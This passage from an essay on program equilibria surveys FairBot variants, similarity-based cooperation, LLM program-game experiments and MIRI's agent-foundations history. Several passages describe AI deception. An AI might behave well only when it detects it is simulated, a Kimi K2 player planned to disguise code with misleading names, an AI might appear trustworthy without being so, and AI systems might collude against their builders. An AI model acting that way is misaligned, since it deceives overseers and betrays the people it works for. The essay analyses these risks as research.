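Agents can also cooperate without proofs by running each other's programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program to see how it would play against FairBot, and copies the result. The random chance of cooperating without running a simulation keeps the simulations from going on forever.

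When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Eventually one of them cooperates outright, and each program earlier in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. On average the chain contains 1/ε programs, or 100 if ε is 1%.

ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, however, because it cooperates with probability ε even with DefectBot. With the payoffs used so far, a defector expects 3ε+(1−ε), or 1+2ε points, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defection therefore gains nothing as long as ε is at most one half. Oesterheld uses slightly different payoffs, for which the limit is two thirds. A smaller ε makes the program less exploitable but increases the number of simulations.

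Oesterheld also proved that ε-grounded FairBot and the original FairBot cooperate with each other:

1. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates, by FairBot's rule.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, whether it cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too.

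Löbian reasoning can therefore work even if only one of the two agents searches for proofs, though the other must still be simple enough for FairBot to prove step 2. PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1−ε. The two cooperate if PrudentBot is changed slightly to accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with at least that probability.

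Simulation suits neural networks better than proof does, because anyone with a copy of a network can run it without understanding it. But the copy must be true, and the simulated system must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation. A program in a program game can't tell, because it receives the same input in either case. A deployed AI system with access to a clock or the internet might notice the difference, then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

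Simulation also has limits as a general method. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) constructed simulation-based programs that support a much wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's earlier program. But they also proved that without a shared source of random numbers, such programs cannot reach every equilibrium that Tennenholtz obtained with programs that compare source code. They note, however, that simulation is less brittle than Tennenholtz's constructions.

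### Cooperation by similarity

To cooperate, agents may need to know much less about each other than their full source code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are. The agents might get this information from a trusted mediator, or by learning that they come from the same code base.

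In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by 0.1, it defects 20% of the time, because its threshold is 0.1 lower and the reported difference is 0.1 higher. The other player defects 10% of the time. With the payoffs used so far, the deviating player gains 0.2 points from its own defections and loses 0.2 from its opponent's, so it breaks even. It would lose points overall if mutual cooperation were worth more.

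Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that a single number measuring how different the players are, if the measure is suitable, is enough to support every cooperative outcome that full transparency allows. They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating and defecting are complicated mathematical functions that a network must learn to approximate. Full mutual cooperation gives each player −1 points and full mutual defection −5. They trained the networks in turns, adjusting each one's weights to score as well as possible against the other.

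In all 26 runs that started from random weights, the networks ended at or very near mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to score well against a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the reported difference was small and to defect as it grew. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was −2.77, somewhat closer to full cooperation than to full defection.

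This is the best evidence so far that learning agents can find cooperation based on partial transparency, but the networks needed special preparation. They cooperated almost fully after the first stage and quickly lost part of that cooperation in the second. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also warn that learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare an agent for an opponent trained to exploit it. The similarity measure could be another weakness, because it averages the difference in behaviour over many inputs, so a network that behaves differently only in rare cases would still look similar.

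### Experiments with language models

Language models can read and write source code, so they are well suited to program games. To test how well models understand such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked each model whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right for 87.6% of the programs. It was still right for 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so its accuracy depended little on these cues. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

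The test is much easier than FairBot's problem because the opponent's behaviour is fixed in advance. A model only has to trace the code for ten rounds, and never has to predict a program that is also predicting the model. An accuracy of 84% or even 88% would also leave many errors for an adversary to exploit.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run. At each stage, the model saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which played ten rounds. The programs could also read each other's current code during play. The researchers told some players just to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive their opponents where this helped.

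The deceptive players did not clearly outperform the rest, and they exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In a simulation of evolution based on average scores in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable. The pure score-maximisers took over in a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking the wrong ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. However, the simulation compared only three types of player, so another program might do better.

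The programs analysed their opponents' code most at the first stage, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model soon settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-Tat needs no access to source code, but it works because the game is repeated, so it doesn't help in the one-shot game that FairBot was designed for.

In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with opponents whose code looked similar. Independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over 20 rounds. Once both had cooperated in a round, they almost always continued. But the instructions suggested cooperating at first and using Tit-for-Tat if the analysis was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much the similarity of the code contributed.

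Judging code by its appearance is also risky. Oesterheld recalled in the interview with Filan that many entries in an early tournament checked whether the opponent's program contained a particular word, and that the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. In one of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's runs, a deceptive player planned to hide a simulation of its opponent behind harmless names and a comment calling it a slightly improved simple rule. This trick would not work against a formal proof, because names and comments do not affect what a program does.

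Lin and colleagues had o4-mini read the other player's program, write a program in response, and revise it using the scores and any error messages. In three simple coordination games, the players reached the best joint outcome almost immediately. Results were unstable in a harder game, in which two agents must collect food together. In the coordination games, both players always receive the same payoff, so neither can gain by cheating the other. These experiments therefore do not test whether the programs can cooperate without being exploited. The finished programs also do not read each other's code, because only the model does that when it writes them.

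None of the cooperation in these experiments is Löbian, because no agent cooperated as a result of finding a proof that its opponent would cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner state that they did not use formal verification. The experiments show that language models can work with strategic code, which is one ability a bounded FairBot would need. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably read code more accurately, but that alone would not make their cooperation Löbian.

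### What more capable systems might do

Defenders of the theorems can accept all this, because they mainly care about what future systems could do. Critch and colleagues want researchers to study open-source agents before such agents become common in the economy. More capable AI systems might be able to redesign themselves so that others can verify their behaviour, or write programs that commit them to a decision. They might also find short proofs about systems that no human understands.

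Even if AI systems learn to cooperate in this way, they may not cooperate with people. An agent that cooperates only to get more of what it wants has no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate anyway. This is why PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. To give such an agent a reason, people would have to make their own choice depend on what the agent will actually do.

This kind of cooperation requires more than an educated guess about what the other agent will do. Suppose people release a powerful AI system because they see a 50% chance that it will share half of its resources with them. If the system would have looked the same to them whether or not it planned to share, it gains nothing by sharing. It does best by appearing trustworthy without being so. FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but people cannot prove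 what a large neural network will do.

If people understood an AI system well enough to verify that it would keep such a bargain, they could probably use that understanding to build a system that helps them without a bargain. But two AI systems might understand each other well enough to cooperate with each other while defecting against the people who built them.

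## Was this research useful for AI safety, and why did MIRI move away from it?

MIRI did not expect real AI systems to meet the theorems' assumptions. It studied modal agents as part of agent foundations, its research on idealised reasoning and decision-making. It called part of this research "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD). MIRI argued that nobody understood good reasoning well enough to build a powerful AI system safely, and that simple mathematical models could reduce the confusion. Most critics have attacked this wider argument and said little about modal agents.

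### MIRI's case for agent foundations

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, explained why MIRI used so much logic when its concern was real AI. He wrote that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". But any such system will have to reason about facts that follow from what it knows and that it has no time to work out, such as the output of a long program. Ordinary probability theory gives no guidance here, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what is certain. MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for handling claims like "this program outputs 7", and Soares was happy to switch when better tools came along.

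Decision theory raises a similar difficulty. To choose an action, an agent compares what would happen if it took each one, but a deterministic program takes only one action, so the other cases are logically impossible. The $5 and $10 problem shows how badly reasoning about those cases can go wrong. Soares's example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an AI system. It seems right for each copy to reason that if it cooperates, the other will too, and that if it defects, the other will defect. But one of those cases contradicts the program's mathematics, and nobody had a general account of how to reason about it.

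Modal agents are a simple setting in which such reasoning has exact consequences. Scott Garrabrant, who later led much of MIRI's agent-foundations work, has said that MIRI concentrated on proof-based agents because it could establish results about them. MIRI kept these models, which most people would have rejected as too unlike real agents, because it wanted to understand agency in general and any tractable example helped. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later described the general problem as that of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and must treat itself as one more physical system.

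Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expected little of the mathematics to survive in its original form. In an email that Soares appended to the comments, Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques useful for a safe AI would have simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". By that standard, the choice between PA and PA+1 would not carry over, and the useful part of the work on modal agents would be the idea that two agents can each make their cooperation depend on verifying the other's without an endless regress.

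Soares also listed Critch's bounded theorem among MIRI's interesting results, as an answer to whether "realistic non-identical agents" can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without being exploited. These agents still act on formal proofs about each other's source code, so "realistic" is too strong a word for them.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, had to decide how much money to give MIRI, and it found the work hard to judge. It recruited twelve reviewers: four of its technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI submitted the five results from the previous 18 months that it considered most noteworthy. Open Philanthropy published reviews of three:

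- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on how a proof assistant can reason about a system like itself;
- *Inductive Coherence*, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements;
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning to predict the results of computations.

The other two results also concerned probabilities for statements that take too much computation to prove or disprove. None of the five was about decision theory or modal agents, and Critch's paper was not among them. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers co-written by Paul Christiano, one of its advisers. The main paper on modal agents was too old, and Christiano was one of its authors.

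The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as the clearest exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. This judgement does not cover the theorems about modal agents, which nobody had reviewed.

Its judgement about relevance does extend to them, because it covered the whole research agenda. The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, Ngo (2026) describes a similar situation in *What just happened?*, writing that developers are much closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence on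 the way.

The comments most relevant to modal agents came from reviewers of the HOL paper. One expected that practical AI systems would rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped, so the obstacles from Gödel's and Löb's theorems would hardly matter. Soares replied that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either, and that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. But he agreed with another reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid these obstacles.

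This concession creates a problem for modal agents, since FairBots also rely on Löb's theorem to cooperate. If uncertain reasoners escape the obstacles because the theorem does not apply to them, they also lose the standard proof of cooperation. Payor's lemma may avoid this problem, but it appeared seven years after the review.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It called its view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and made the grant partly because of MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities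 to mathematical statements. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance. The result that improved MIRI's standing was therefore about uncertain reasoning, which Soares had said was meant to replace pure logic.

### Dewey's estimates

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda during the review and published a fuller assessment the next year, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). As he reconstructed the argument for this work, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Even minor design mistakes could then be catastrophic, and designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes.

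Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that HRAD would supply the missing account:

| Claim about HRAD | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| It will be applicable to early advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| If mature, it would significantly help to align them, supposing researchers did little other alignment work | about 20% |
| The same, allowing for other alignment research | about 10% |

Dewey's estimate drops to 10% because he has hopes for a rival approach, in which developers train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. If that approach works, HRAD has little to add.

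Dewey doubted that the research would apply to real AI systems, mainly because he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real one. The best-known description of this kind is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but MIRI hoped for more than inspiration. Dewey also expected that a promising theory would have won more support among AI researchers.

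Dewey was much warmer about decision theory, and was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on it was a very significant step forward for philosophy. Dewey based this opinion mostly on conversations with a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously. Few others had taken it up, which Dewey attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. Modal agents belong to this part of the programme, so Dewey comes closer than the 2016 reviewers to judging them, as good philosophy with a low chance of practical use. The percentages, however, are for HRAD as a whole. Dewey's examples of parts that might turn out to be necessary for reliable AI were logical uncertainty and a problem about induction, not decision theory.

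Soares replied in the comments that early design choices can cause lasting trouble even when they look small. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. Soares did not claim that an AI system must be free of bugs or proven safe. The hope was that HRAD would give engineers the right concepts, as the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes have done. When Dewey asked which failures a particular HRAD topic would prevent, Soares answered that open problems usually don't correspond simply to individual kinds of failure, and that a better general understanding would help with many.

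That may be true of basic research, but it makes the case hard to test and gives little support to any single result. Someone who accepts everything Soares says about Shannon and Turing still has no particular reason to think modal agents will turn out to be that kind of theory.

Dewey thought that even a 10% chance of success justified some funding for HRAD, because few other funders would support it. Dewey also thought MIRI was then about the right size.

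### Does rationality have a precise theory?

In 2018, Richard Ngo questioned whether the theory MIRI was looking for exists. He suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do this with fitness, although they need the concept, because it depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings. Ngo called the opposite view "realism about rationality". That view makes it natural to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal decision theory.

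Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that this was not the real disagreement, because he too thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum. But he argued that biologists who saw similarities across all animals would still want to discover the theory of evolution, even if nobody could ever write down a fitness equation.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then explained why precision matters. Engineers build complicated things in layers, and each layer must be reliable enough for people to build on it without thinking about how it works. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python does not think about the circuits that add the numbers. An imprecise theory can still guide people on matters directly related to it, as the theory of evolution helps doctors understand antibiotic resistance, but its errors accumulate if they build further layers on top. Shah thought MIRI's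 theories would have to pass through at least two layers, since they would have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AGI.

Demski answered that biologists have built further theory on fitness, such as the theory of kin selection, and that security experts look for an argument with few assumptions, each very likely, rather than relying on precise predictions. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory several layers removed from that system cannot make anyone confident in them. Demski agreed with Shah that the crux was whether a theory of rationality can be precise enough to support the layers built on it.

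Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, found that the two sides were often arguing about different goals. HRAD might aim only to make people less confused, or to produce a theory precise enough to build an agent from scratch, or to predict the behaviour of any agent. Rice mostly doubted that MIRI's case depended on the last goal. If it did not, showing that no theory can predict arbitrary neural networks would not refute the case MIRI's researchers usually made.

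Modal agents fit awkwardly into this debate because their theory is already precise. Ngo's doubt therefore does not apply to the theorems, although they offer some support for one part of it, because they show that even within this well-defined class, no agent does best against every opponent. Shah's objection is more damaging, because nobody has shown how to extend the theory's precision even one layer up, to a trained network.

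### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It made technical research its main work in 2013, the year of the workshop on modal agents. In May 2016 it announced that it would pursue a second agenda alongside agent foundations, on systems developed from then-current machine learning.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI had also been pursuing new lines of research since 2017 and would keep most of the results private. Its agent foundations research continued in public. Soares described the purpose of all MIRI's research as "deconfusion", or turning muddled questions into ones that people can think about clearly.

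Two years later, MIRI reported that the private research had largely failed. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The report was about this newer programme, and Garrabrant's group continued to work on agent foundations, though people sometimes cite the report as the end of that work.

The larger change came in January 2024, when MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought that alignment research, including MIRI's own, was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a superhuman AI, and that the best remaining hope was for governments to stop the development of such AI. MIRI parted ways with its agent-foundations team later that year, and some of the team's members continued their work independently.

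Opinion outside MIRI remained divided in 2026. Ngo, who was sceptical in 2018, is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align AGI systems built from neural networks. On this view, researchers who understood intelligence could use that understanding to align a system that others had built without it. A contributor credited in the 2014 paper on modal agents took the opposite position in reply to an earlier post by Ngo, saying that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems now under development and is "only" a very enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy.

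### What was the programme for?

People also disagree about what MIRI had been trying to do. The LessWrong post *Modeling versus Implementation* states that MIRI intended to build transparent agents based on Bayesian decision theory. David Manheim, who had written with Rice about how HRAD might help, called this wrong in a May 2025 comment. According to Manheim, MIRI's researchers wanted to design reliable agents only in the sense that a high-school physics student may want to build rockets, and they knew they did not yet understand enough to try. He said they gave up because removing confusion was so slow that, as language models advanced, they no longer expected to finish in time.

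Ngo agrees with the post, and understands MIRI to have argued, as a justification for building its own AGI, that nobody could align systems like today's. Ngo cites Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, who recalls a plan from around 2013 for a small team to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" and knows of no clear retraction until much later. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) fits this recollection. In it, a participant predicts that the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasts this with what people would build from scratch if they thought about safety from the beginning.

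The two accounts are compatible if MIRI hoped to build an AGI eventually and saw its theory as preparation. Its 2015 statement, *MIRI's Approach*, describes the aim as ensuring that new AI systems have a positive impact, without specifying who would build them. Under either account, modal agents were a way to study decisions, not a component of an AI system. Soares wrote in 2016 that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal".

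### Does MIRI's departure count against the theorems?

MIRI's leaders said they gave up on agent foundations because they thought time was short. That would be a reason to abandon any slow line of research, however sound, so it does not support the conclusion that the results on modal agents don't apply to real AI. Nobody at MIRI announced an error in the proofs, and Critch went on extending them in 2022 and 2023.

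Slow progress is better evidence, because a theory that keeps failing to develop may be on the wrong track. But very few people were working on the theory. Garrabrant estimated that over about a decade MIRI averaged only four agent-foundations researchers whose progress outsiders could judge. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, added that most of MIRI's projects had not aimed directly at a general theory of agency, so their results are weak evidence of how hard such a theory would be to find.

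MIRI's researchers turned most of their attention away from proof-based agents years before the institute gave up agent foundations. By 2016, when MIRI chose its five best recent results, it was already concentrating on probabilities for mathematical statements, and Garrabrant describes later moves towards embedded agents and then abstraction. This fits what Soares had said about using logic until better tools arrived. It suggests that the researchers saw proof as a replaceable part of the model, which is a reason not to expect future AI systems to cooperate through proofs in exactly this way.

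Of the reasons MIRI moved away from this research, only the rise of language models bears directly on whether the theorems apply. Developers now build systems whose behaviour is very hard to prove anything about, and this would be true even if MIRI had kept its team.
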